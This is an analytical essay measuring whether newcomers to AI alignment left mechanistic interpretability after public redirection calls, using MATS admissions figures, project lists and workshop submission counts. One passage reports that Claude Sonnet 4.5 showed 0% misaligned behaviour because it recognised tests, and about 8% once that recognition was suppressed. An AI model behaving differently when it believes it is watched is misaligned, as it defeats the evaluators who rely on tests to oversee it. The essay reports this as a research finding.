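# Measuring whether newcomers heeded calls to leave crowded alignment research agendas

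## What the calls asked for and what heeding them would mean

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and to find out when the systems do something else. The field is small and divided into agendas, which are lines of research with shared methods or aims. One agenda, mechanistic interpretability, has attracted especially many beginners. Its researchers explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal computations. A training procedure, not a programmer, sets that behaviour by adjusting billions of numbers until the outputs are good, and the developers do not know what any one number means. They can, however, read all the numbers and change them while the model runs. A typical project might look for a pattern of internal activity that appears whenever the model receives a harmful request, then suppress it and see whether the answer changes.

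Many people enter the field through a fellowship, in which a beginner spends a few months on a project under an established researcher. Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, has supervised about 50 such beginners. In an interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he described MATS, one of the best-known fellowships. Applicants pick a mentor from a list and often go through that mentor's own application process. Those accepted work full-time in Berkeley for a couple of months and meet their mentor once a week. Nanda has found that this much supervision is often enough for someone new to the field to produce a top conference paper in three or four months. One mentor's group is called a stream, and all the fellows admitted in one round are a cohort. So a newcomer, meaning someone choosing a first or second alignment project, often commits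 to an agenda when applying for a fellowship.

Since 2023 several established researchers have said in public that too many newcomers commit to the same few agendas, interpretability above all. In these statements, or redirection calls, they have urged people to leave those agendas, stay away from them or work differently. Counting interpretability projects before and after the calls is not enough to show whether newcomers listened, partly because the researchers wanted different things from different people.

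### Four calls and a reply

The earliest of the four main calls is Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, from August 2023. Nanda had listed twenty ways interpretability might reduce the risk from AI, and Segerie rejected most of them. He argued that whatever one wants to do with interpretability, one can probably do better without it. If DeepMind announced that it had discovered deception in a language model, he expected that ordinary prompting would have contributed more to the discovery than any study of the model's internals.

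Segerie taught courses on AI safety, used interpretability to interest students, and regretted having steered too many of them into it. He complained that too high a proportion of junior researchers were doing interpretability instead of other technical work. At the end of the June 2023 round of ARENA, a training course in AI safety skills, 14 of the 16 research projects were on interpretability. Apart Research's interpretability hackathons drew 3.12 times as many participants as its other hackathons. He was less confident that the proportion was too high among senior researchers. He wanted most of the people whom interpretability attracts to do something else afterwards, unless they had a strong comparative advantage in interpretability. His suggested alternatives included technical work in support of AI regulation, benchmarks for dangerous capabilities, adversarial training and critiques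 of other agendas. He still thought some researchers should work on interpretability.

Sixteen months later, John Wentworth (2024), in *The Field of AI Alignment*, compared most alignment researchers to the drunk who searches for his keys under the streetlight because that is where he can see. He argued that they work on problems that yield results, whether or not those problems are the ones that matter, and that the field rewards them for it. Wentworth did not single out interpretability, and he told the researchers he was criticising that he was writing for the people who recruit newcomers, not for them. University effective altruism clubs, he wrote, mostly supply ordinary science and engineering undergraduates. He wanted the field to look for people with roughly the technical skill of a physics postdoc and let them form a community mostly separate from the existing one. He doubted that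 training could replace years of technical study, so an undergraduate who agreed with him would have had to begin a long course of physics rather than switch projects.

Nanda's own call is the hardest to pin down. Robert Wiblin interviewed him on 17 and 21 July 2025, and 80,000 Hours released the conversation in September. The written summary has a heading on why interpretability is "probably too popular relative to other alignment research", but that is the summary's wording, and Nanda's statements in the transcript are narrower. He had come to think that too large a fraction of the field was working on ambitious interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer a network completely, though he did not want that fraction to be zero. He said that one should expect interpretability as a whole to be oversubscribed, partly because the puzzle is so absorbing. He thought that people who are an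 unusually good fit for interpretability should do it, and that someone who is "kind of indifferent" should probably go to a more neglected subfield. He mentioned AI control, which is about using a model safely even if it is working against its overseers, and model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave in order to study the misbehaviour.

In the same 80,000 Hours conversation, Nanda recruited for his own stream. Applications for his January cohort were open until 12 September, and he said he would love to hear from anyone interested. This is consistent with his advice, because he wants every part of AI safety to grow, including interpretability, and he thinks people apply to too few things and are bad at judging their own fit. But a listener could have followed the advice exactly and still applied to Nanda's stream along with three others.

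On 1 December 2025 his team went further in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), reporting that over the past year they had given up on complete reverse-engineering and calling on others to join them. They wrote that, "on the margin", more researchers who share their goals should take a pragmatic approach, in both industry and academia. Pragmatic interpretability means applying interpretability skills to concrete safety tasks and measuring success on those tasks, without aiming at a full account of the model. Before starting their next project, researchers are advised to name a "North Star" (a stepping-stone goal that matters for safety) and a "proxy task" (an objective test on today's models that tracks progress towards that goal). The team also recommends trying simple methods first, for at least a few days, and setting a time limit on exploratory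 work, which for themselves is an aggressive two weeks. If a project makes no use of what interpretability researchers are especially good at, they suggest that the researcher should perhaps do something else.

Their favourite example comes from Anthropic. When Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, it measured a rate of 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Researchers found the direction in the model's internal activity that corresponded to being tested and subtracted it, and the rate rose to about 8%. Nanda said in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, that the long effort to reach near-complete understanding had contributed nothing useful to this fix, which needed only the difference between the model's activity on two prompts.

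Nanda and colleagues at DeepMind also addressed the objection that ambitious reverse-engineering might not be overcrowded at all. They called it fair and said they found it "pretty hard to tell". Their impression was that most people in the field preferred curiosity-driven basic science, but they gave no count. So more than two years after Segerie's tally of ARENA projects, the people making the most prominent call were still relying on an impression of how crowded their own agenda was.

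Four days later, Leo Gao (2025) replied in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that ambitious work was alive and worth joining, which for a newcomer is a call in the opposite direction. He was writing for himself, not for the OpenAI interpretability team. He argued that understanding why a safety method works gives some warning before it fails, and that the next generation of systems may look very different from this one. He also disputed that ambitious work lacks feedback, saying that the field has metrics so strict that every existing technique scores zero on them, and that progress means satisfying stricter and stricter ones. As evidence that the field is advancing, he compared circuits, the parts of a network that carry out particular behaviours. In 2022, researchers needed more than two dozen attention heads, with 64 channels each, to explain one simple behaviour. His group now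 explains behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, though in models that it trains from scratch to be interpretable. He asked the field to value rigour more highly in such papers, and he listed open research directions.

On 18 December, *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) responded to both posts, arguing that each was partly right but incomplete. Someone choosing a project that winter could have read three different recommendations from three knowledgeable people within three weeks, so any effect of "the December call" is an effect of the whole exchange. The exchange was also fairly close-knit, since Nanda had commented on drafts of both Segerie's attack and Gao's defence.

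A year later, another large team changed direction. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted substantially away from its long-term aim of fully understanding neural networks and now concentrated more on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey gave the team's reasons and did not ask newcomers for anything. Still, anyone who hopes for a job there now has a reason to work pragmatically that has little to do with whether an essay persuaded them.

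### Leave, rework, or go somewhere in particular

An author can ask people to leave an agenda, to change how they work within it, or to take up a named problem that too few people work on. The table sorts the calls into these three kinds and gives the change that should appear in the data if newcomers heeded them.

| Call | Request | Kind | Change if newcomers heed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segerie, August 2023 | Most junior people should do something other than interpretability | Leave, with a list of destinations | Interpretability's share falls |
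| Wentworth, December 2024 | Recruit people at physics-postdoc level to the core problems | Named neglected problem | Entrants' backgrounds change; work on the core problems grows, perhaps in new venues |
| Nanda, on 80,000 Hours, September 2025 | People without a strong preference should choose a neglected subfield | Leave, with named destinations | Interpretability's share falls, but only through the undecided |
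| Nanda and colleagues, December 2025 | Take a pragmatic approach | Rework | Interpretability's share holds; its pragmatic part grows |
| Gao, December 2025 | Keep pursuing full understanding | Opposite direction | The ambitious part holds or grows |

The effect of a call to leave an agenda is easy to test in the agenda people leave but hard to test in the ones they join. If interpretability loses 12 percentage points and the leavers spread evenly over eight other agendas, each gains only 1.5 points, which is too little to notice. Some leavers may also drop out of the data, because several of Segerie's preferred destinations lie in or near AI governance, and a dataset of technical alignment projects may not include governance work. If 40 of 100 newcomers work on interpretability and 10 of them move to governance, interpretability's true share falls to 30%, but a dataset limited to alignment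 would count 30 people out of 90 and show 33%.

An agenda's total share of projects does not show whether newcomers heeded a call to rework it. A newcomer who would have done ambitious interpretability and now does pragmatic interpretability has heeded the DeepMind team, but the count of interpretability projects is the same either way. Detecting the change requires someone to read the projects and judge how the researchers measure success.

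The number of recorded departures also depends on how the agenda is defined. Nanda and colleagues sort projects into a two-by-two grid by whether they use a model's internals and whether their purpose is understanding. Mechanistic interpretability in their strict sense is one cell, the use of internals for understanding. They now want their work to cover three of the four cells, leaving out only standard machine learning. By their account, the fix for Sonnet 4.5 falls outside the strict cell because the researchers used the internals mainly to control the model. If ten fellows imitated that project, a coder using the strict definition would record ten departures from mechanistic interpretability, while a coder using the broad one would record none. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), a survey of the field's agendas, already lists pragmatic interpretability under its own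 heading, so relabelling could account for part of any recorded fall.

When a call names a problem, the main measure is the share of newcomers who work on that problem, and it matters little where they come from. Wentworth's call is still unusual, because he described the people he wanted more exactly than the projects, and he wanted them in a separate community. A researcher who looked only at the usual fellowships and forums might therefore miss the call's effect, even if it succeeded completely.

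### Heeding as a difference between two shares

An agenda's share is its fraction of all applicants, places, papers, posts, grants or jobs in a period. The counterfactual is what that share would have been had nobody published the call. Heeding is then the difference between the two among newcomers:

heeding = observed share − counterfactual share

Newcomers heeded a call to leave an agenda if that agenda's share fell, and a call to work on a neglected problem if that problem's share rose. For a call to rework an agenda, the relevant measure is the share of interpretability projects that are pragmatic.

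We need to compare shares of entrants rather than counts because the field has been growing. Suppose that 40 of 100 entrants choose interpretability in one year, and 100 of 400 do a few years later. Interpretability's share has fallen from 40% to 25%, although its count has risen by 150%, because the number of entrants choosing other agendas has grown fivefold, from 60 to 300. Someone who looked only at the number of interpretability projects would wrongly conclude that newcomers had ignored the calls. In a shrinking field, counts can cause the opposite error. If 40 of 100 becomes 30 of 50, the number of entrants choosing interpretability falls by a quarter while its share rises to 60%.

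But the share can fall without newcomers heeding the calls. The same move from 40% to 25% could happen even if the kind of people who used to enter the field still chose interpretability at the old rate, 40 out of 100. The other 300 entrants might be new sorts of people, perhaps lawyers and security engineers, and 60 of them might choose it. That makes 100 of 400, so the share has fallen to 25% without anyone changing their mind.

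The effect of the calls depends on what interpretability's share would have been without them. Suppose the share fell fifteen points, from 40% to 25%. If it would have dropped to 27% anyway, the calls account for two points of the fall. If growing enthusiasm would otherwise have carried it to 45%, they account for twenty points, which is more than the raw fall. If it would have dropped to 20%, the calls made interpretability *more* popular than it would have been. This last case is plausible because the 80,000 Hours interview contains only a few minutes of advice to consider other subfields, alongside several hours of a gifted communicator explaining why interpretability is fascinating, tips for getting started and an invitation to apply.

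The result also depends on whether one measures interpretability's share of applications or of applicants' first choices. The listener described earlier had planned to apply only to an interpretability stream, but now applies to that stream and three others. Interpretability has gone from all of this person's applications to a quarter, yet they may be just as willing to do it, and probably will if Nanda accepts them. If that stream is still their first choice, a share of first choices would show no change.

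Segerie's figures are the natural starting point for a comparison over time, but they are weaker than they look. The ARENA round had only 16 projects, so one project more or less changes the share by six percentage points. The course was also not a neutral sample, since Nanda recommends ARENA's tutorials for learning interpretability. The hackathon figure compares attendance between types of event, so converting it to a share requires knowing how many events of each type Apart Research held.

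### From reading a post to publishing a paper

Several steps separate an essay from a change in an agenda's share of newcomers' work, and people drop out or slow down at each. The fellowship delays below come from Nanda's account to 80,000 Hours and his application deadline. The rest are rough estimates.

| Step | Likely delay after the previous step |
|---|---|
| The newcomer reads the call, or hears of it | Days to weeks; a year or more if it arrives through a course or reading list |
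| The newcomer is persuaded | None to several months |
| The newcomer applies to a different stream or programme | Up to about six months, until a round opens |
| The programme admits the newcomer and the work begins | About four months from deadline to start |
| The newcomer produces a piece of work | Three to four months |
| The work appears in public | Weeks for a forum post or preprint; six months or more for a conference |

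A listener immediately persuaded by the September 2025 interview could have applied by 12 September, started in January 2026, finished a paper around May, and presented it at NeurIPS, the large machine learning conference, in December 2026. That takes fifteen months if nothing goes wrong. A reader of the DeepMind post of 1 December 2025 had missed that application round. Starting in mid-2026, they might have a draft by the autumn and a conference paper in 2027. Conference proceedings therefore contain almost nothing yet that could be evidence of whether newcomers heeded the DeepMind post, but application forms and forum posts from 2026 could contain some. Enough time has passed since Segerie's call for every step to happen twice. Wentworth's call would take the longest to heed, because most people with the training he wants are in the middle of other careers.

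A call's effect on the overall share of applicants is also small because only some of them see it, and only some of those act on it. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 prospective applicants lean towards interpretability. Half of the 400 see the call, and one in five of those is persuaded to apply to another agenda. That would be a respectable result for a blog post, but it amounts to 40 people and lowers interpretability's share from 40% to 36%. In a cohort of 100, chance alone typically moves the share by about five points.

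Competitive admission can hide a call's effect on newcomers. Segerie noted that the interpretability streams at MATS were among the most competitive, and Nanda told 80,000 Hours that a shortage of mentors' time often limits a subfield's growth more than a shortage of interested people. If 200 people would have applied for eight places and 50 of them take the advice to go elsewhere, applications fall by a quarter, but the mentor still fills all eight places, and the numbers of fellows, projects and papers stay the same. The work can also change without the call persuading any newcomers. If a mentor reads the call and offers different projects, eight fellows who never heard of it may do pragmatic work. The definition above counts this as an effect of the call.

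Even the starting date is imprecise. The DeepMind team had been changing course throughout 2025, and Nanda and colleagues thanked many people who had made the same points before them. Nanda had made much of the argument to Wiblin in July. A comparison that splits at 1 December counts anyone who heard the argument at a workshop or from a mentor that summer, and acted on it, as "before", so it understates the difference between the two periods.

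## Fellowship applications and places

A fellowship makes people choose an agenda in writing and by a deadline, so its admissions are a good place to look for the effect of a call to leave crowded agendas. MATS has published a good deal about its admissions, but some of the figures reflect what newcomers wanted and others reflect what MATS had room for, and the two are easily confused.

### How interest becomes a place

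MATS chooses its mentors before its fellows, so it has settled most of what a cohort will work on before newcomers see the list of streams. For the winter of 2024–25, 87 researchers applied to be mentors and requested a total of 223 fellows, while MATS expected to admit 80. Twelve advisers rated the applicants. MATS generally accepted those who averaged at least 7 out of 10, added some rated between 5 and 7 to keep the research varied, and then set the number of fellows each mentor could take.

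Newcomers then go through several stages, which MATS (2026) described for its summer 2026 round (cohort 10.0). Applicants gave their background and selected the broad research tracks that interested them. A language model screened out those who clearly fell short, and automated scoring then removed about 60% of the rest. The remaining applicants chose particular streams and ranked them by preference. Each stream ranked the applicants it wanted, and MATS made offers based on those rankings.

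Applications therefore show what newcomers want from the available options, while places mainly show which mentors MATS selected. Demand has some influence on places. In summer 2023, one mentor took nobody because they found no application good enough. But a place is poor evidence of what its holder wanted. According to MATS's *B2 — Stream–applicant matching*, 40 of the 108 people who accepted an offer in cohort 10.0 joined the stream they had ranked first, 50 joined one they had ranked lower, and 18 joined one that was not on their list, often because they had not submitted a list. People who end up in interpretability also don't always arrive committed to it. Five of Nanda's eight fellows in summer 2025 had done very little of it before.

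### A naive test of the August 2023 call

Segerie published his call between the application rounds for two MATS cohorts, which seem to offer a before-and-after comparison. The summer 2023 fellows had chosen their streams before the essay appeared. MATS announced that autumn that applications for the winter 2023–24 cohort would close on 17 November, or 10 November for Nanda's stream, so those applicants had about three months to read the essay. About a fifth of the summer cohort's final projects involved mechanistic interpretability, and 52% of the winter cohort's final presentations featured interpretability. A naive reader would conclude that interpretability's share more than doubled after the essay urged junior researchers to leave the field, and that the call backfired.

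Part of the jump comes from comparing different categories. The winter figure of 52% covers all interpretability work, while the summer figure covers only mechanistic interpretability. Mechanistic interpretability featured in 37% of the winter talks, so the closest comparison is between about 20% in summer and 37% in winter. This comparison is still approximate, because some summer projects counted towards several categories and not every summer fellow's work appeared at the final symposium.

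The remaining rise is still large, but the mentors had changed too. Only 6 of the 23 winter mentors had also mentored that summer. The new mentors included Adrià Garriga-Alonso, Jesse Hoogland and Daniel Murfet. MATS's *AI Interpretability* lists Garriga-Alonso as a specialist in neural network interpretability, and Hoogland and Murfet study how structure forms inside networks during training. John Wentworth, who later published his own call in December 2024, mentored in the summer but not in the winter. MATS was short of money, so it rationed fellows among the mentors, and Nanda's stream had 10 of the 63 fellows.

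These decisions could have doubled interpretability's share of projects regardless of what applicants thought of Segerie's essay. Suppose that interpretability mentors had a fifth of the places in summer and two-fifths in winter, and that half of the people who would have applied to them in winter took Segerie's advice and went elsewhere. In streams with many applicants per place, the other half would still have filled every place. Interpretability's share of projects would have doubled even though the call had been very effective.

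The number of applications to each mentor would be much better evidence. Nanda and Lee Sharkey, both interpretability researchers, mentored in both cohorts, so a drop in their applicants between cohorts would have been evidence that newcomers heeded the calls. MATS evidently had these numbers, because it reported that acceptance rates ranged from 0% to 31% across the summer mentors and from 2.6% to 33% across the winter ones, but it didn't say which mentor had which rate.

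Some newcomers also encountered the argument too late for it to affect their application. Nanda trained 30 people remotely for a month before the winter programme, then kept 10. One of their discussion topics was "Is Mech Interp Useful?" Anyone persuaded to leave by that discussion had already been counted as an applicant to an interpretability stream.

MATS judged that mechanistic interpretability had been over-represented in the winter cohort. For the next cohort, it planned to give interpretability a smaller proportion of mentors and fellows, and to give more to evaluations, control and scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot easily check). The summer 2024 cohort, by MATS's account, had about 90 fellows and 40 mentors, at least four of them in governance. For winter 2024–25, interpretability researchers who applied to mentor fared worse than applicants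 from evaluations or from oversight and control.

MATS therefore intended any fall in interpretability's share of its places after early 2024. Segerie may have helped persuade the people who run the programme, but his call would then have worked by changing the supply of places.

### The 2026 selection analysis

The most detailed admissions figures come from a set of 31 linked analyses, dated 10 May 2026, that covers cohorts 6.0 to 10.0. The set is unsigned and its front page names no publisher, but it is almost certainly MATS's own work, because it uses application forms, mentors' evaluations of their fellows and an alumni survey, which an outsider would be unlikely to have, and refers to the people who ran admissions as "we". References to things "saved to project memory" suggest that an AI agent did much of the analysis. The written conclusions sometimes contradict the tables above them,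 so the tables are more reliable.

MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* gives the number of completed applications and the applicants' education.

| Cohort | Completed applications | Applicants at doctoral level |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 (summer 2024) | 1,184 | 20% |
| 7.0 (winter 2024–25) | 878 | 24% |
| 8.0 (summer 2025) | 1,454 | 27% |
| 9.0 (winter 2026) | 1,296 | 28% |
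| 10.0 (summer 2026) | 2,210 | 8% |

More people apply for summer than for winter, so summers are best compared with summers. Completed applications to MATS rose by 52%, from 1,454 for summer 2025 to 2,210 for summer 2026, but MATS had shortened the general application for 2026 so that most people needed only one or two hours (MATS, 2026). MATS records 98 fellows in the summer 2025 cohort. It accepted 4.3% of first-stage applicants and about 7% of those who completed every stage, so roughly 2,300 people must have entered the first stage. The 2,210 people who completed the shorter application may therefore represent no more interest than the 2,300 who started the longer one.

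The education column is the closest these data come to a test of Wentworth's call for the field to recruit people with about the technical skill of a physics postdoc. The share of applicants with doctorates was already rising when he published the call in December 2024. According to MATS, most cohort 7.0 mentors had closed their applications by then, on 6 October. The share then rose by three points in cohort 8.0 and one point in cohort 9.0, no faster than before. The fall to 8% in cohort 10.0 is hard to believe. The four education levels add up to between 98% and 101% of applicants in earlier cohorts but only 75% in cohort 10.0, which leaves a quarter with no recorded level, and many of them may hold doctorates. The recruits Wentworth wanted for his separate community also might never have applied to MATS.

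MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* tracks applicants from the first form to the offer, for cohort 10.0 only. It counts 2,203 applicants, including seven who applied twice and are counted once each. An applicant counts as ranked if at least one stream put them on its list. MATS's *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* uses ranking as the main outcome because cohort size limits the number of offers but not the number of applicants ranked.

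| Track | Applied | Reached the choice of streams | Ranked | Offered a place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical | 1,683 | 638 | 147 | 107 |
| Theory | 687 | 229 | 75 | 36 |
| Policy and strategy | 445 | 201 | 30 | 17 |
| Technical governance | 373 | 157 | 25 | 20 |
| Compute infrastructure | 277 | 69 | 14 | 6 |
| All applicants | 2,203 | 804 | 189 | 126 |

Applicants could tick several tracks, so the track figures add up to far more than the total. The 2,203 applicants made 3,465 selections, about 1.6 each, and the tracks' offers add up to 186 although only 126 people received one. The 76% of applicants who ticked the empirical track did not necessarily all prefer it, since many also ticked theory or governance and did not have to choose between them.

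The tracks are also too broad to measure responses to the calls about interpretability, because the empirical track combines interpretability, evaluations and control. Someone who had planned to work on interpretability but chose control after listening to Nanda on 80,000 Hours would have ticked "Empirical" either way. In winter 2024–25 MATS still sorted its mentors into five tracks, including one for interpretability, which was gone by summer 2026. A count of applicants by those five tracks would have been far more useful.

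### How crowded were the interpretability streams?

One of the 31 analyses, MATS's *A6 — Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles*, separates the agendas. It groups the streams in and around the empirical track by the kind of research they do, and counts the people who applied to at least one stream in each group. The last two columns below show that count divided by the number of streams and by the number of people ranked.

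| Group of streams | Streams | Applicants | Ranked | Applicants per stream | Applicants per person ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 8 | 604 | 41 | 76 | 15 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 11 | 699 | 60 | 64 | 12 |
| Control and oversight | 13 | 627 | 59 | 48 | 11 |

Interpretability attracted the fewest applicants of the three but also had the fewest streams. It was the most crowded per stream, with over 50% more applicants than control and oversight. The gap is about 40% when measured per person ranked. That agrees with Nanda's view that the agenda is oversubscribed, though the excess is modest. Someone who moved from interpretability to evaluations would have found only slightly less competition.

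Dividing applicants by streams is a rough measure, however, because the table counts people, not the applications each person made. For interpretability, the calculation gives 604 applicants, or 76 per stream. The average mentor would have had 76 applications to read if each person had applied to one stream, but 302 if each had applied to four. MATS set no limit on the number of streams, and the three pools overlap heavily. Together they contain 1,930 entries, but only 804 people reached this stage by one of MATS's counts and 1,059 by another, so the average applicant appears in about two pools. Many of these people were probably keeping their options open, as Nanda had advised.

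Streams also differ in size. MATS's *D2 — How consistent are streams with the central composite?* leaves out streams that ranked fewer than five people, and the rest ranked between 5 and 24. A stream may be a single researcher or a coalition. The "megastream" that Anthropic and OpenAI researchers share with several other organisations covers control, oversight, model internals and more, and its fellows settle on a project only after the programme begins, so assigning such a stream to one agenda is partly guesswork. Team Shard, whose work spans interpretability and control, counts in both groups.

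The table also leaves out Nanda's stream, which MATS excluded because he selects his fellows through a separate process. MATS also excluded three mentors who had dropped out, including Garriga-Alonso. Nanda is the best-known interpretability mentor, so without his stream 604 is probably too low, and the figure of 76 per stream may be too. MATS's *A4 — Did the special-advance pathways add value?* still found 23 of his trainees in the main applicant pool. Of these, 13 were ranked, although Nanda himself may have made some of the rankings.

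### The cohort that applied after the DeepMind post

Cohort 10.0 was well timed for measuring the response to the DeepMind team's call for pragmatic work. The general application opened on 16 December 2025, fifteen days after the post, and closed on 18 January 2026. Applicants who passed the scoring chose their streams after that. Many of them could have read the post, Gao's reply, or both.

The grouping of streams by agenda covers only cohort 10.0, so there is no earlier interpretability share to compare it with. Even if MATS grouped cohort 9.0 the same way, the change in application procedure would make the comparison harder. In 2023, candidates applied to a particular mentor, who read the application, and some mentors set demanding tasks. Nanda asked for about ten hours of work on a small open problem in mechanistic interpretability, so applying to him showed a serious preference. In 2026,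 applicants could add another stream to a list with much less effort, so a typical application is weaker evidence of what the person most wanted.

The new central scoring might have removed people who heeded a call. Research skills made up half of an empirical applicant's score, and MATS multiplied that half by 1.0 if the person's experience directly matched the streams they wanted, by 0.85 if it was adjacent, and by 0.6 if it was distant. An applicant with a year of interpretability projects and equal marks on every part of the assessment would keep their full score if they asked for interpretability streams. If they asked for control streams instead, they would lose 7.5% of it if MATS judged their experience adjacent, or 20% if MATS judged it distant. Some switchers near the cut-off would have failed for that reason, and the figures by agenda include only people who passed it.

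The streams also selected for different skills. Among applicants to interpretability, a high mark in mathematics was the strongest predictor of being ranked. For control and oversight, software engineering and soft skills mattered more. (According to the written conclusions, control streams also marked mathematicians down, but mathematics has a small positive weight in the table.) A mathematician who moved to control out of conviction might well have failed to get a place, and any count of fellows would then leave them out.

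Nanda's stream is the most serious omission here, because it offered exactly the kind of work that the DeepMind team recommended. It also ran on a different timetable. *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (DMANET, 2025) appeared on the mailing list on 24 November and gave a deadline of 23 December, so the team's post came out in the middle of his application period.

Nanda's application files could be unusually informative. If his applicants still submit a small research project, as they did in 2023, anyone with access could read several years of them and judge how many tried to solve a concrete safety task and how many tried to explain a mechanism. But applicants tailor their work to the person assessing it. In 2025 Nanda told them that his interests had changed and gave them a long list of problems that now excited him, so even applicants who disagreed with the DeepMind post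 had reason to send him a pragmatic project.

The choice of mentors also makes fellowship places harder to interpret. In MATS's descriptions of the summer 2026 streams, Nanda takes "a pragmatic approach to interpretability" and Arthur Conmy, a co-author of the DeepMind post, tests interpretability techniques on safety problems against simpler methods. The Alignment Research Center, a small non-profit, wanted mathematically strong fellows to work on a systematic, theoretically grounded way of explaining how networks behave, which is closer to the ambition that Gao defended. Conmy's stream ranked eight people and the Center's ranked six, but those numbers mostly reflect how many fellows each could use. Comparing how many people put each stream first with the figures from the year before would show much more about whether newcomers were moving towards pragmatic work.

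The next cohort does not make the series easier to compare over time. For autumn 2026, with an application deadline of 7 June, MATS added tracks for biosecurity and for founding organisations and building the field, and moved from two cohorts a year to three. Biosecurity applicants lower interpretability's share of applications even if the number applying for interpretability stays the same, and there is no earlier autumn cohort for comparison.

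### Project lists from MATS and elsewhere

Lists of projects are easier to find than application data. After summer 2025, MATS published galleries of the talks and posters from its 98 fellows. A reader could sort these by agenda and do the same for later cohorts. Using one definition throughout would avoid the confusion between "interpretability" and "mechanistic interpretability" that spoils the 2023 comparison. The result would be a good history of what MATS fellows worked on, but it would cover only people who got places, not everyone who applied.

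SPAR, a part-time programme that pairs beginners with mentors for research projects, labels its projects by subject. It offered 137 projects for spring 2026. Of the first 53 on its list, six (11%) are labelled "mechanistic interpretability". Those 53 may not be typical of the rest, and they include work on biosecurity, chip monitoring and the legal status of AI systems, so the figure is not comparable with a share of technical alignment projects. The labels are also inconsistent. A project that would train one model to find odd behaviour in another by using the second model's internal activity is labelled only "alignment", while one on making model calculations reproducible is labelled "developmental interpretability".

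Segerie himself offered to supervise a SPAR project comparing the risk thresholds in the major AI companies' safety frameworks, which is close to the technical support for regulation that he had recommended in 2023. A newcomer who joined it would be doing what he asked for, whether or not they had read his essay. The project would also be on the list even if no newcomer wanted it, because the list shows what mentors offered before anyone applied.

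Someone could repeat Segerie's ARENA tally for later rounds of that course, and AI Safety Camp, another programme for beginners, publishes its teams' work. Both would show what participants ended up doing, but finding out what they would have chosen requires their application forms.

### The table a programme would have to publish

To settle whether newcomers' preferences moved, a programme would have to publish how many applicants in each cohort put each agenda first. It would have to count each person once, however many streams they applied to, and count pragmatic and ambitious interpretability separately. It would also have to keep the wording of the question and the list of agendas the same from one cohort to the next.

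MATS already has part of this data, because applicants to its cohort 10.0 ranked their streams. Someone there could label each stream with an agenda, add the people who applied separately to Nanda, and count the first choices. The counts would be a baseline for later cohorts, though only for people who had passed the scoring. It would be useful to have a separate count for people who had also applied in earlier years, because they made up about a quarter of cohort 10.0, by the figures in MATS's *Part B — 10.0 process & design questions*, and some had chosen an agenda long before the latest call.

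First choices among streams still depend on who is mentoring. If a famous control researcher joins the programme, some applicants will put that stream first because of the mentor, which will raise the count for control. It would be better to ask everyone on the general form, before they see the list of mentors, which agenda they would most like to work on if every agenda had a place for them. This would add one question to a form that takes an hour or two, and with three cohorts a year, MATS would have a short time series by the end of 2027.

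## Paper and workshop submission counts

Fellowship programmes keep most of their application data private, but anyone can count papers. Papers also go back to well before August 2023, and they are evidence of finished work rather than the mere intention an application shows. But interpretability can appear to grow rapidly or to shrink over the same few years, depending on how you count.

### How to build a paper series

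One of those choices is where to look. For *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched Web of Science and Scopus, two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research, for papers that combined a term for AI with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They found more by following citations from 11 influential papers, then read the 2,783 candidates and kept 383. They left out forums such as LessWrong and included few preprints (papers posted online before peer review), but a newcomer's first project often appears only in those places. The search also ended on 1 November 2023, within three months of Segerie's essay, so at best it could provide a baseline.

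Their search terms also determined what counted as AI safety. The largest group of papers they found dealt with noisy data and outliers, a long-standing machine learning topic that few alignment fellows would recognise as their field. Under this definition, interpretability would be a small part of safety no matter how many newcomers chose it.

The papers then need sorting into agendas. Keyword matching is quick, but it misses papers that don't use the usual phrase and picks up unrelated ones, since "alignment" can also mean lining up two images. A language model can apply a written definition to thousands of abstracts, though someone has to check a sample of its decisions.

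The calls were about interpretability's share of alignment research, so measuring the response requires dividing the number of interpretability papers by the number of alignment papers. Dividing by all machine learning papers instead shows whether interpretability is growing faster than machine learning as a whole.

Finally, the analyst should date each paper from when the work began, because that is when the author chose the agenda. NeurIPS set its 2026 deadline for full papers at 6 May. A newcomer who spent four months on a paper for that deadline chose the topic around New Year, a few weeks after the DeepMind team's post of 1 December 2025. Sorting papers by conference date would place that choice a year after the post. Few papers record when the work began, so the analyst has to subtract a typical project length from the submission date.

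### The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop

The most direct measure of interest in the agenda is the number of papers submitted to the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop. This one-day meeting has run twice at ICML, the International Conference on Machine Learning, and once at NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference. Arditi, Arcuschin and Lee (2026), who chaired the workshop's programme, reported the number of submissions each time in *An analysis of AI-generated content at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop*.

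| Edition | Workshop submissions | Submissions to the host conference | Workshop as a percentage of host |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICML, July 2024 | 143 | 9,653 | 1.5% |
| NeurIPS, December 2025 | 320 | 21,575 | 1.5% |
| ICML, July 2026 | 801 | 24,661 | 3.2% |

The conference totals for the two later editions come from NeurIPS's *Fact Sheet* (2025) and ICML's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The 2024 total comes from Paper Copilot's *ICML statistics*, an independent tally. It is consistent with ICML's *Fact Sheet* (2024), which lists a 27.5% acceptance rate and just over 2,600 accepted papers, implying about 9,500 submissions.

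Workshop submissions grew 5.6-fold in two years. ICML's own submissions grew about 2.6-fold over the same period, so the workshop roughly doubled relative to machine learning as a whole.

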